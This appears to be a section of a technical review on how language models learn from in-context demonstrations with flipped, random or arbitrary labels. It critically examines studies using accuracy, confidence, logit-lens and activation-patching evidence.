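The small test sets are less of a problem for the main result, because an average over 600 answers has a sampling error of roughly 4 points either way. Scores of 22.5% and 31% are therefore clearly below chance. For a single dataset, the error is about 10 points, so a score of 45% would not be clearly below chance.

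### Filling the prompt with demonstrations

Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations per prompt, so they could not tell whether a model that kept predicting the original labels would switch to the flipped ones if given more demonstrations. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured performance at every number of demonstrations that fit in each model's context window. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine datasets.

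At each forerunner token, the model predicts that demonstration's label from the earlier demonstrations, so the predictions from a single run give a full learning curve.

Besides accuracy, they recorded the log-likelihood of the correct label and the entropy of the prediction, which measures uncertainty. Assuming natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 nats when two labels are equally likely. The table shows some of their results with the longest prompts, for film reviews (SST-2, two classes) and news topics (AG News, four classes).

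| Model | Random labels: loss of log-likelihood, SST-2 | AG News | Flipped labels: rise in entropy, SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Random labels made the correct answer less probable in almost every case where natural demonstrations did better than guessing. A loss of 0.51 nats means the probability of the correct label falls to about 60% of its former value, on geometric average. This drop often did not show up in accuracy. Among the Falcon models on SST-2, only the 40-billion-parameter version lost much accuracy, although confidence fell in the others too. In the LLaMA models, accuracy fell more often and sometimes approached chance.

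Kossen and colleagues think that Min and colleagues missed the effect because they did not measure probabilities, stopped at 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models were close to guessing. All four reasons are plausible, and the last two fit the findings of Yoo and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues. Lower confidence shows that the prediction depends on the labels, but the model may not be fitting the pairing of inputs and labels. It may instead have detected that the labels are random and begun to reproduce that randomness, as Kossen and colleagues acknowledge for other kinds of task.

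To rule out knowledge from pretraining altogether, the researchers took private messages between two of them and asked models to say who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, so those models must have learned the difference between the two writers from the demonstrations.

With flipped labels, the models, including some with 7 billion parameters, often predicted the flipped label more accurately than chance. This contradicts Wei and colleagues' claim that small models do not change their predictions. But the models remained less certain than with natural labels, and the curves levelled off before the prompt was full. For LLaMA-2 7B on SST-2, entropy was 0.52 nats higher with flipped labels, so its predictions were on average at least as uncertain as a 79-to-21 split. Telling the model in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference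 later.

Kossen and colleagues infer that no number of demonstrations can overcome the associations from pretraining. The levelling-off supports this only within the prompt lengths these models accept. Their standard for overcoming the associations is also demanding, since the model must be as confident as it is with natural labels. A model that gives the flipped label nine times out of ten has overridden the word's meaning for most purposes, even if it is less confident.

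The curves may level off because adding demonstrations mostly divides a nearly fixed amount of attention among more labels, as Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B. If other models behave the same way, R stops growing once the prompt has a fair number of demonstrations, and P keeps its share of the margin. Nobody has tested this explanation on LLaMA or Falcon, and Gao and Gao's prompts were much shorter.

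The order of the demonstrations also affects predictions. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of natural and flipped demonstrations, with all of one kind before the other. The predictions tended to follow whichever kind came last. Flipped demonstrations therefore have more influence near the query, which is consistent with the stronger attention to recent labels described in the previous section.

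### A formula for long prompts

Agarwal and colleagues' 2024 work on many-shot learning, which uses dozens to hundreds of demonstrations, included a test with swapped sentiment labels. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave the model sentences from financial news and swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

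Their formula treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the labels have their usual meanings or that they have the new ones. After N demonstrations, the log-odds in favour of the new meanings are

b + γN^(1−α)

The starting value b is negative because the model initially favors the labels' usual meanings. γ measures how strongly the demonstrations count, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each additional demonstration count for less than the one before. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the hypotheses become equally probable after 16 demonstrations if b is −4 and after 64 if b is −8, so doubling b quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. The probability of the new label stays low at first, rises steeply around the point where the hypotheses are equally probable, and then levels off.

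The formula, with an added term for steering, predicted the model's behaviour on flipped labels well (a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data). Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations, here one that pushes the model towards the flipped labels. In the paper's main experiments, the model usually learned to answer like a certain kind of personality within 128 demonstrations. It needed many more to adopt the flipped labels.

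This result is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit. In the formula, the log-odds grow without bound, so a long enough prompt would make the model certain of the new meanings, whereas Kossen and colleagues saw confidence level off. The high correlation is not conclusive, because a curve that levels off somewhat short of certainty could fit nearly as well, and part of the variation comes from the steering. Still, the result suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model can reverse its labels when the prompt is long enough.

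### Eight demonstrations and a rate that must be zero

Krishna Kumar reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, partly with the same model. He tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with one to eight demonstrations and five random seeds, and concluded that few-shot prompts cannot override label meanings at this size. His main evidence is the "semantic override rate", which was zero in all 320 combinations of model, task and seed. But the rate requires an answer to match both the original and the flipped label, which is impossible, so the zeros neither support nor contradict his conclusion.

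The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more useful. The table shows the results on SST-2 in percent. All columns except the last give agreement with the original labels.

| Model | Natural, 8 demonstrations | Flipped, 1 | Flipped, 4 | Flipped, 8 | Agreement with flipped labels, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
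| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 37.0 |

Flipped demonstrations changed every model's answers, though Gemma 3 4B mostly kept to the original labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the focus of the paper's main text, was close to chance at 52.6%, as expected if its R and P were about equal. The same model without instruction training agreed with the flipped labels 62.6% of the time, so it had begun to reverse its answers.

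Accuracy was also still falling when the experiment stopped. In six of the eight models, it dropped by at least 10 points between four and eight demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations on two-class tasks, and Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that a model may need far more. Krishna Kumar also left the instruction in the prompts unchanged, which worked against the flipped labels. The results therefore show that eight demonstrations are usually too few to reverse a label's meaning in such prompts, but they don't rule out that models of this size can do it.

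A low score on flipped prompts has to be compared with the score on natural labels. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct agreed with the original labels 34.8% of the time when the labels in the prompt were flipped. But it scored 42.9% with natural labels, so flipping doesn't explain most of its errors.

His strongest evidence for resistance comes from tasks with more than two labels. For AG News, he shifted each of the four labels to the next one, so that world news became sports, sports became business, and so on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the original label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The remaining 35% fit neither rule. The demonstrations disrupted the original classification but didn't establish the new one. A four-way shift is harder to learn from eight examples than swapping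 two labels, since each class appears only about twice.

On QQP, a test for duplicate questions, even flipped demonstrations improved the same model's accuracy on the original task, from 40.6% without demonstrations to 71.6%. Natural demonstrations raised it to 78.4%. As in Min and colleagues' experiments, seeing the format and the kind of text seems to have helped more than the wrong labels hurt.

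### Other recent tests and the gap at the top

Two more papers from 2025 suggest different conclusions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters all improved on flipped labels with up to 32 demonstrations. Some of them were state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. But the improvement is relative to having no demonstrations, and that baseline is low when the flipped labels count as correct. For example, a model that gets 70% on a two-class task without demonstrations would get 30% when scored against flipped labels, so it could gain 15 points and still be below chance, which is 50%.

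*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped in the demonstrations, in-context learning alone did very badly, while training the model's weights on the flipped examples worked much better. "Yes" and "no" may be especially hard to reverse because each flipped demonstration gives a false answer to a plain question.

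A limited search of preprints found no flipped-label test from 2025 or 2026 on a model clearly above 12 billion parameters. Bigelow and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only on personalities. The evidence on large models still comes from PaLM, OpenAI's 2022 models, and the 2023 LLaMA and Falcon models, so it is unknown how readily current frontier models follow flipped labels.

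## Tests with labels unrelated to the task

Unlike flipped labels, whose meanings conflict with the demonstrations, labels such as "foo" and "bar" have no meaning related to the task. P, the part of the margin due to word meaning, therefore drops to about zero, and only R remains. Any accuracy reliably above guessing must then come from the pairings of inputs and labels in the demonstrations.

A poor score can still understate what a model learns from ordinary labelled examples, because arbitrary tokens are harder to copy. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that R was about 2.9 nats with word labels such as "animal" and "food", but the whole margin was only 1.6 nats with symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Many more heads can move a word like "animal" to the output than an arbitrary token.

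### Foo and bar in models of different sizes

Wei and colleagues gave the models from their flipped-label test the same kind of prompt with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones, which lost very little. Code-davinci-002, apparently the largest Codex model, did about as well with numerals, letters or names of fruit as with natural labels. Adding demonstrations helped large models more than small ones.

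On two datasets, only the larger models did better than guessing. The table shows results with eight demonstrations per class.

| Task | Near guessing | Well above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | PaLM 8B and 62B, the two smaller Codex models | PaLM 540B, code-davinci-002 (over 80%) |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | PaLM 8B, the two smaller Codex models | PaLM 62B, code-davinci-002 (over 80%) |

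Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to learn which label goes with which class, without help from the labels' meanings, emerges with scale. But small models already beat guessing on SST-2 and three other datasets, often with few demonstrations. On SST-2 with unrelated labels, text-ada-001, the smallest InstructGPT model, scored 80% and the next larger one scored 91%, so these models can evidently attach a label like "foo" to a class. On RTE, they may be unable to tell the classes apart in the first place. GPT-3's largest model, davinci, did no better than guessing on RTE even with natural labels. If such a model fails with "foo" and "bar", that isn't evidence that it can't learn the pairing.

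Tests with unrelated labels also show that some models learn pairings they appear to ignore when the labels are flipped. On SST-2, text-curie-001 scored about 94% with unrelated labels but only about 20% with flipped ones, counting agreement with the flipped labels as correct. One would expect this if R were, say, 2 nats and P were 3. The margin would be +2 with "foo" and "bar" but −1 with flipped labels, so the model would keep to the original labels even though it had learned the pairing.

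However, the small models did much worse when Wei and colleagues kept the SST-2 queries but took the demonstrations from Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews. Text-ada-001 fell from 80% to 44% and the next model from 91% to 61%, while the two larger models they tested lost 4 points or less. The small models had probably attached the labels to something narrower than sentiment, or needed demonstrations that closely resembled the query.

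The smallest Codex model got worse at using unrelated labels when the prompt used "Review:" and "Sentiment:" instead of "Input:" and "Output:", while the largest model's performance hardly changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that words like "Review" and "Sentiment" encourage small models to rely on what they learned in pretraining.

### Classifying points instead of texts

To test whether the effect of size extends beyond language, Wei and colleagues replaced the texts with points, each a list of N whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. They drew random coefficients a and a random point p, and labelled a point x according to whether

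a·x > a·p

The prompt contained 16 points from each side but did not give a or p. With 16 numbers per point (N = 16), code-davinci-002, the largest model, beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the smaller Codex models beat it by no more than 9. Because the test used 100 points, only code-davinci-002's result was clearly above chance. That model still beat guessing with 64 numbers per point.

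The PaLM models, which differ only in size, could all do the task with up to eight numbers, the most their prompts had room for, and size made little difference. The evidence for a size effect therefore comes from the Codex models, whose sizes are undisclosed and which may also differ in other ways. No model beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier.

The task may also be easier than it looks. The published procedure appears to draw the coefficients from the same range as the points, which makes them all positive, so points above the threshold tend to contain larger numbers. Suppose a model ignored the coefficients and only checked whether the numbers in x added up to more than those in p. For large N, the two sums' difference has a correlation of about 0.87 with a·x − a·p, and the signs then agree with probability

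1/2 + arcsin(0.87)/π ≈ 0.83

A model would have to estimate the cut-off from the demonstrations, which would lower its accuracy somewhat. But it could still easily reach 69% by associating "foo" with "large numbers", without estimating 16 separate coefficients.

### Recognising a task and learning a pairing

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two ways in which demonstrations can help. In task recognition, the model works out from the texts and labels which familiar task it faces, then applies what it knows from pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of texts and labels. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

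p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the query, y is its predicted label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the text and label of each demonstration. The right-hand side has the same texts and labels as the left but doesn't specify which label belongs to which text, so shuffling the labels would change nothing.

The researchers used random labels to measure recognition and unrelated labels to measure learning. Natural labels allowed both. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets with up to 32 demonstrations. In the main experiments, the unrelated labels were numerals. Because "0" is associated with "negative", the researchers reassigned the numerals to the classes for each prompt. They also removed wording that could reveal the task.

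| Labels | Effect of a larger model | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | almost none | almost none |
| Unrelated | large gain | large gain in large models, little in small ones |

With eight random-label demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing, and the smallest OPT model about 5. Small models mostly did worse with unrelated labels than with random ones, while the largest models did better with unrelated labels. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and GPT-3 davinci did as well with unrelated labels as with natural ones. LLaMA-65B also improved, but it still did better with natural labels.

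The davinci result conflicts with that of Wei and colleagues, who found that davinci often lost more performance than any other GPT-3 model when they replaced natural labels. The two groups used different datasets, templates and labels, and neither tested which difference mattered. The number of demonstrations probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Wei and colleagues gave twice as many.

A larger model could recognise the task better and still be no more accurate with random labels, because these disturb a model more if it relies more on how inputs are paired with labels. Kossen and colleagues' finding that random labels lower confidence makes this a real possibility. Flat accuracy with random labels therefore doesn't establish Pan and colleagues' conclusion that recognition does not improve with scale.

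The evidence for learning is stronger, though it varies with the task. Performance with unrelated labels rose less with model size on natural language inference tasks such as RTE than on sentiment classification. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

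Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their "task learning" might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the demonstrated pattern to a concept from pretraining. The labels "foo" and "bar" are new to the task, but a model that succeeds with them may have learned the distinction between the classes during pretraining.

### Which classes can take an arbitrary label

Gao and Gao tested this by varying what distinguished the classes. They also checked whether a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could distinguish the classes in each case at the arrow before the label. The layer numbers below appear to refer to Qwen3-4B.

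| Distinction | Readable at the arrow | Attaches to a label |
|---|---|---|
| English or Spanish | by layer 8 | weakly, through layers 10–20 |
| Topic, sentiment, implied meaning | by layer 13 | yes, through layers 21–29 |
| Word parity, third letter, digit rules | at no layer | no |

A model can use a distinction between inputs that has nothing to do with their meaning. In one prompt, lines of invented words ending in "-om" have the label "quil", and lines of words ending in "-ak" have the label "zorp". The model can use this rule but not one about a word's third letter. Tokenisation may be part of the reason, because a model receives words or pieces of words, without direct access to single letters.

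Gao and Gao added the missing class signal by hand, as described earlier, and raised accuracy on word parity from 50% to 71%. They added it at layer 16, to the query and to the label positions that matched the query's class. Accuracy on two other tasks rose by about 20 points. Adding the signal to labels of the wrong class lowered accuracy. Results were similar in SmolLM3 once they adjusted the strength of the signal.

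The experimenters worked out which demonstrations matched the query and marked them, so the model did not learn parity in this experiment. The gain only confirms that the later lookup works once the class is present, which suggests that the model probably lacks the class itself. Adding the repeat signal, which normally enables the lookup, did not help on these prompts.

This implies that demonstrations attach a new symbol to a distinction the model already represents, rather than creating the distinction. That would explain why small models can use "foo" and "bar" as labels for sentiment but not for entailment, and why the required model size differs between tasks.

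An experiment by Wei and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced words in the demonstrations and the query with other words from the same prompt, always swapping a given word for the same replacement. Small models' accuracy fell to about chance once 25–50% of the words had been replaced, and large models' accuracy usually did so at 75–100%. With every word replaced, even code-davinci-002 and PaLM 540B did no better than chance on almost every dataset. The prompt still contained a pattern because the substitution was consistent, but the texts were no longer intelligible to the models.

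Gao and Gao call the link between probe results and learning correlational. They tested few distinctions, and the ones that failed also have other things in common, such as depending on single letters or digits. A direct test would be to train a model to represent word parity without showing it any labelled demonstrations, then check whether it can use parity in a prompt. The limit is also specific to the model, since a larger one may represent distinctions that a 4-billion-parameter model does not.

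### Demonstrations that all have the same label

The experiments so far concern which label the model chooses, but the labels in a prompt also show which words count as answers. Liu (2026) studied this in *In-Context Fixation*, using six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and prompts with eight demonstrations. In the main task, the model classified short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as referring to a dog or a cat.

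When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models almost never answered "dog" to a description of a dog. Accuracy on these queries was 0% in four models, 1% in another and 12% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 51–86% when the prompt contained each label equally often. Three of the models gave similar results on sentiment, temperature and size.

These scores cover only the class missing from the labels. A model that always answers "cat" is right about every cat, so its accuracy over both classes would be 50%. The lookup described by Gao and Gao would also make accuracy collapse for only one class, because readers that copy labels would have only "cat" to copy.

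The models may still have been able to distinguish dogs from cats. When Liu corrected for Pythia-1B's bias towards each label, estimated from an input without content, accuracy on the missing class rose from 0% to 60%. Much of the collapse therefore came from a general bias towards "cat" that outweighed the evidence in the query.

Changing one label can greatly affect accuracy, and the label's position can matter even more. Qwen3-8B scored 0% on dogs with eight "cat" labels, but 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label. A single "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the query, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. This is an extreme case of the preference for recent labels found in other models.

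The models also copy the form of the answer. When the labels were "very positive" and "very negative", three models gave "very" a probability of 74–98% as the next word. When the label was just "positive", they gave "very" a probability of about 0.01% or less.

### Nonsense labels and Bayesian accounts

Liu then gave each demonstration a random label from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models put a combined 42–67% of the probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. When all eight labels were "foo", that word got over 92%. Liu concludes that models treat the displayed labels as a complete list of possible answers.

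The low probability of "dog" is weak evidence for this. Without any demonstrations, the three models in a four-animal version of the task also gave the correct animal a probability of 0.2% or less, although they usually ranked it above the other three. "Dog" was never a likely next word, so the nonsense labels could not have lowered its probability by much. Between a third and more than half of the probability fell outside the five displayed words, which is hard to reconcile with those words being a complete list.

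Liu further argues that the result contradicts the Bayesian account of in-context learning proposed by Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. On that account, a model infers a hidden concept shared by the demonstrations and predicts accordingly:

p(y | prompt) = Σ over concepts c of p(y | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt)

Bigelow and colleagues use the same framework, with concepts the model learned in pretraining. Liu reasons that varied nonsense labels don't fit any coherent concept, so a Bayesian learner should remain uncertain and return to sensible answers.

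But "the answers are arbitrary words from a small set" is also a concept. Suppose a task with ordinary answers produces a nonsense label once in 100 demonstrations, and a task with arbitrary labels always does. Eight nonsense labels then favour the arbitrary task by 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, to one. Even a learner that started with odds of a million to one against the arbitrary task would become almost certain of it and give "dog" practically no probability.

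Such a learner would not put everything on the five displayed words either, since the set might contain others. A standard Bayesian rule for sets of unknown size gives the labels already seen a total probability of

n / (n + α)

where n is the number of demonstrations and α is larger if new labels are more likely. With n = 8, values of α from about 4 to 11 produce the observed 42–67%. The figure of over 92% for "foo" alone requires an α below 0.7, which is reasonable because eight identical labels suggest a very small set. Liu likewise accepts that identical labels are strong Bayesian evidence for a task with a constant answer. These values of α are chosen to fit the results, so they show that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference, not that the models perform it.

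The four-animal experiment is a better test. If a model treats the displayed labels as a complete list, omitting "dog" should exclude it, whatever the other labels are. If the model instead infers the concept "animal" from "cat", "bird" and "fish", it should still allow "dog". The table gives the probability of "dog" for descriptions of dogs.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
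|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog, cat, bird and fish equally | 32.7% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Cat, bird and fish only | 3.5% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
| Cat only | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Liu emphasises that leaving "dog" out of the displayed labels lowered its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4. But Llama and Qwen still gave it 35–41%, far more than without demonstrations. In these two models, the displayed labels influence which answers are likely but don't rule out others. Pythia-1B kept more closely to the displayed labels, picking "dog" over the other animals only 1% of the time.

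The Bayesian account remains consistent with this partly because it is so flexible. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any hidden information that helps in-context learning as a possible concept, so almost any output fits. A stricter test would require specifying the concepts and their starting probabilities before looking at the answers. Xie and colleagues could do this for small models trained on artificial data, but the concepts an ordinary language model learns are unknown.

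Liu's second argument against Bayesian accounts is that the correct answer seems to appear in the middle layers before the demonstrated label replaces it.

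## Whether the model works out the class before choosing a label word

If the correct answer appears in the middle layers and the demonstrated label replaces it later, the model may be classifying in two stages. It would first work out the query's class in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then choose the word that the demonstrations pair with that class. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) calls these stages inference and verbalization. A model judging whether one sentence follows from another would make the same inference whether the labels were "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog".

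In the lookup that Gao and Gao describe, the model works out the query's class before choosing a label word. Two heads write the class at the answer position, and later heads use it to find matching labels. But a model could also compare the query's wording with that of the demonstrations and copy labels from similar texts, without working out the class. Or it could process the query differently from the start depending on the labels, relying on the meaning of "true" in one prompt and on the pairings of texts and labels in another.

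### Moving an answer from one prompt to another

Tao and colleagues tested the hypothesis by activation patching. They ran one prompt with the task's usual labels, "true" and "false", and another with a different query and the labels "cat" and "dog", where "cat" stood for "true". Then they copied one layer's whole vector at the answer position from the first run into the second. Suppose the first run outputs "true" and the second, without the patch, outputs "dog". The output after the patch depends on what the copied vector contains.

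| Output after the patch | Likely content of the copied vector |
|---|---|
| "dog" | no answer yet, or none that the second run can use |
| "cat" | the class, but not yet the word |
| "true" | the word itself |

If the model works out the class before choosing a label word, "cat" should appear in some band of middle layers. Finding no such band would weaken this hypothesis, and finding a different consistent pattern would be stronger evidence against it.

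All three outcomes occurred, in the expected order. In Gemma-7B, patches in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output as "dog". In layers 18 to 20, at least 70% of outputs changed to the predicted word for nearly every set of labels, and in later layers "true" gradually replaced it. Tao and colleagues found similar bands of layers in three other models, usually with 16 or 32 demonstrations.

| Model (number of layers) | Entailment (MultiNLI), "cat" and "dog" | Film reviews (IMDb), "cat" and "dog" | News topics (AGNews), "a" to "d" |
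|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (28) | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–19 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 15–19 | 17 | 16–18 |
| Gemma-2-27B (46) | 24–29 | 24–27 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (80) | 34–52 | 39–52 | 35–47 |

The split is less clear on AGNews. Even in the middle layers, many patches produced the first prompt's label or a related word such as "science" or "politics". Tao and colleagues suggest that the model starts choosing the word earlier when there are more classes. Alternatively, the copied vector may already have favoured topic words because the first prompt used natural labels.

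The two 7-billion-parameter models also had trouble with some entailment tasks. On RTE with "foo" and "bar" as labels, Gemma-7B was 63% accurate and Mistral-7B 57%, and the researchers report no band for either. They did not patch these models on ANLI, a harder entailment dataset, because accuracy was too low. These missing results are not evidence against two stages, since a model that can't classify the query has no reliable answer to transfer.

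A more serious concern is that the copied vector might encode the query's text. In the second run, the model could then compare that text with the demonstrations there and work out the class itself. To check this, Tao and colleagues changed the task instead of the labels. For example, the task in the first prompt was to decide whether the second sentence contained a negation, while the task in the second was to judge entailment. Patched outputs began to follow the first task's answer at about the same depth as before, though less consistently, so the vector must contain more than the text. But both prompts used "true" and "false", so the patch may have transferred one of these words rather than an abstract answer. Changing the task and the labels together would help distinguish these possibilities.

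The first prompt also always had the usual labels, so the experiment shows that a run with "cat" and "dog" can use what a run with "true" and "false" has computed, but not that it computes the same thing on its own. Patching in the opposite direction would test this. A linear probe gives some correlational evidence that it does. The researchers trained the probe on Gemma-7B's answer-position vectors with "true" and "false" as labels, and it also classified queries well under other labels in layers 15 to 20, though its accuracy under those labels fell to chance in the last eight layers.

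### Reading an answer before the last layer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for early answers with the logit lens, a method that turns the vector in any layer into predictions for the next token. A model normally does this only with the vector from its last layer, h_L:

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L)

LayerNorm rescales the final layer's vector, h_L, and the matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model computes each token's probability from these logits. The logit lens replaces h_L with the vector from an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

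Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training. It also reads along directions that affect the model's output, while a probe can pick up information the model never uses. But W_U is suited to the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information in other directions, which the lens would miss or distort. The tuned lens, a later variant, reduces this problem by training a separate conversion for each layer. The lens can also assign one label a higher probability whatever the input. Halawi and colleagues corrected for this in two-class tasks by checking whether the correct label's probability was above its median for the dataset.

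The experiments covered eleven models and 14 datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations. The misleading prompts consistently gave each class another class's label, so in a two-class task the labels were swapped. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and misleading demonstrations. The two accuracies then diverged, and accuracy with misleading demonstrations fell in the later layers. In GPT-J, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

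The researchers also removed the later layers, or only the attention heads or MLPs in those layers. The table shows percent accuracy with misleading demonstrations. The standard error is about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
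| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Only GPT-J improved substantially, and removing only its late attention heads produced nearly all of the improvement. The differences for GPT-NeoX were within the margin of error. But the effect also appears in Llama-2-7B, where the prediction read from layer 19 was more accurate than the final output on all 14 datasets.

When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, predictions from the middle layers were no better than guessing. This would be expected if the lens detects the review's class through the ordinary meaning of the label words, since a representation of "good review" can raise the probability of "Positive", but there is no reason for it to raise that of "A". The middle layers could therefore still represent the class, but the lens results with natural labels are not evidence of an answer independent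 of the label words.

### Heads that copy misleading labels

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each one by how much more it attended to labels of the query's class than to other labels. They chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. Removing these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, and accuracy with correct demonstrations hardly changed. Removing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's.

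Halawi and colleagues call these heads "false induction heads", but they behave much like the readers that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B. The score that selects them depends on the class of each demonstration's text, not on whether its label is wrong, so the heads would presumably also copy correct labels from correct demonstrations. Removing them may do little harm then, because the meaning of the label words supports the same answer. These results therefore don't require GPT-J to have a separate mechanism for false demonstrations.

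### When every demonstration has the other label

Liu reports a sharper reversal in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. The model was given descriptions of dogs after eight demonstrations labelled "cat". In layers 9 to 11, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for about 100% of the descriptions. By layer 14, the share had fallen to 0%.

With balanced labels, the lens accuracy also reached about 100% in the middle layers and then fell to 49%, so a large part of the drop happens without one-sided demonstrations. The 100% may be partly an artefact, because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, and a lens biased towards "dog" would get all of them right. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt controls for such a bias. It does so for the difference between the prompts, but it doesn't show that the model had recognised the dogs. Scoring descriptions of cats in the same layers would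 show how much of the result is bias.

Liu also argues that a Bayesian learner would not compute the correct answer and then discard it. But Bayesian accounts describe the model's final probabilities, not the order in which its layers compute them. A network could work out the answer for the ordinary task first, then give it little weight because the demonstrations favour another task.

The causal evidence comes mainly from Pythia-1B. At the answer position, Liu replaced the attention outputs in layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a prompt that had the same query but balanced labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, compared with 44.3% in the balanced prompt. Liu reports that the replacement closed 98.4% of the gap on average (95% confidence interval 84% to 112%). The average across all 560 possible sets of three layers was only 18%, so a few layers account for most of the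 difference.

However, the balanced prompt contains "dog" labels, so the patched attention outputs can include "dog" copied from them. The experiment locates where the demonstrations affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the model worked out the class before choosing a label word.

Patching five layers of Llama-3.2-1B recovered 89% of the gap. Three of them, layers 7, 9 and 10, come before the drop that the lens detects. The two prompts must already have differed there in ways that matter to the answer, although the lens later gave both about 100%. (Patching all sixteen layers recovered 100%, but a patch that complete would succeed in any transformer.)

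### Why removing the heads did not restore "dog"

In Pythia-1B, patching just four heads recovered 87.6% of the gap. But when Liu removed heads by setting their output to zero, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero. The paper's results section identifies the removed heads as the two that added most to the score of "cat", but its discussion identifies them as the four patched heads.

Removing a head is a weaker change than patching it. Suppose ten heads each add 0.5 nats in favour of "cat", for a total lead of 5 nats. Removing four of them leaves a lead of 3 nats, while replacing their outputs with ones that each add 0.5 nats in favour of "dog" leaves a lead of 1 nat. Patching a set of heads can therefore change the answer even if the model doesn't need those heads to keep its original answer.

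Liu suggests that other heads also compensate for the missing ones. The removed heads evidently support labels in general, since accuracy fell on balanced prompts too. Removing heads did help in GPT-J. Perhaps this is because the misleading demonstrations still contained every label, so the meaning of the correct one could determine the answer once the copying was weaker.

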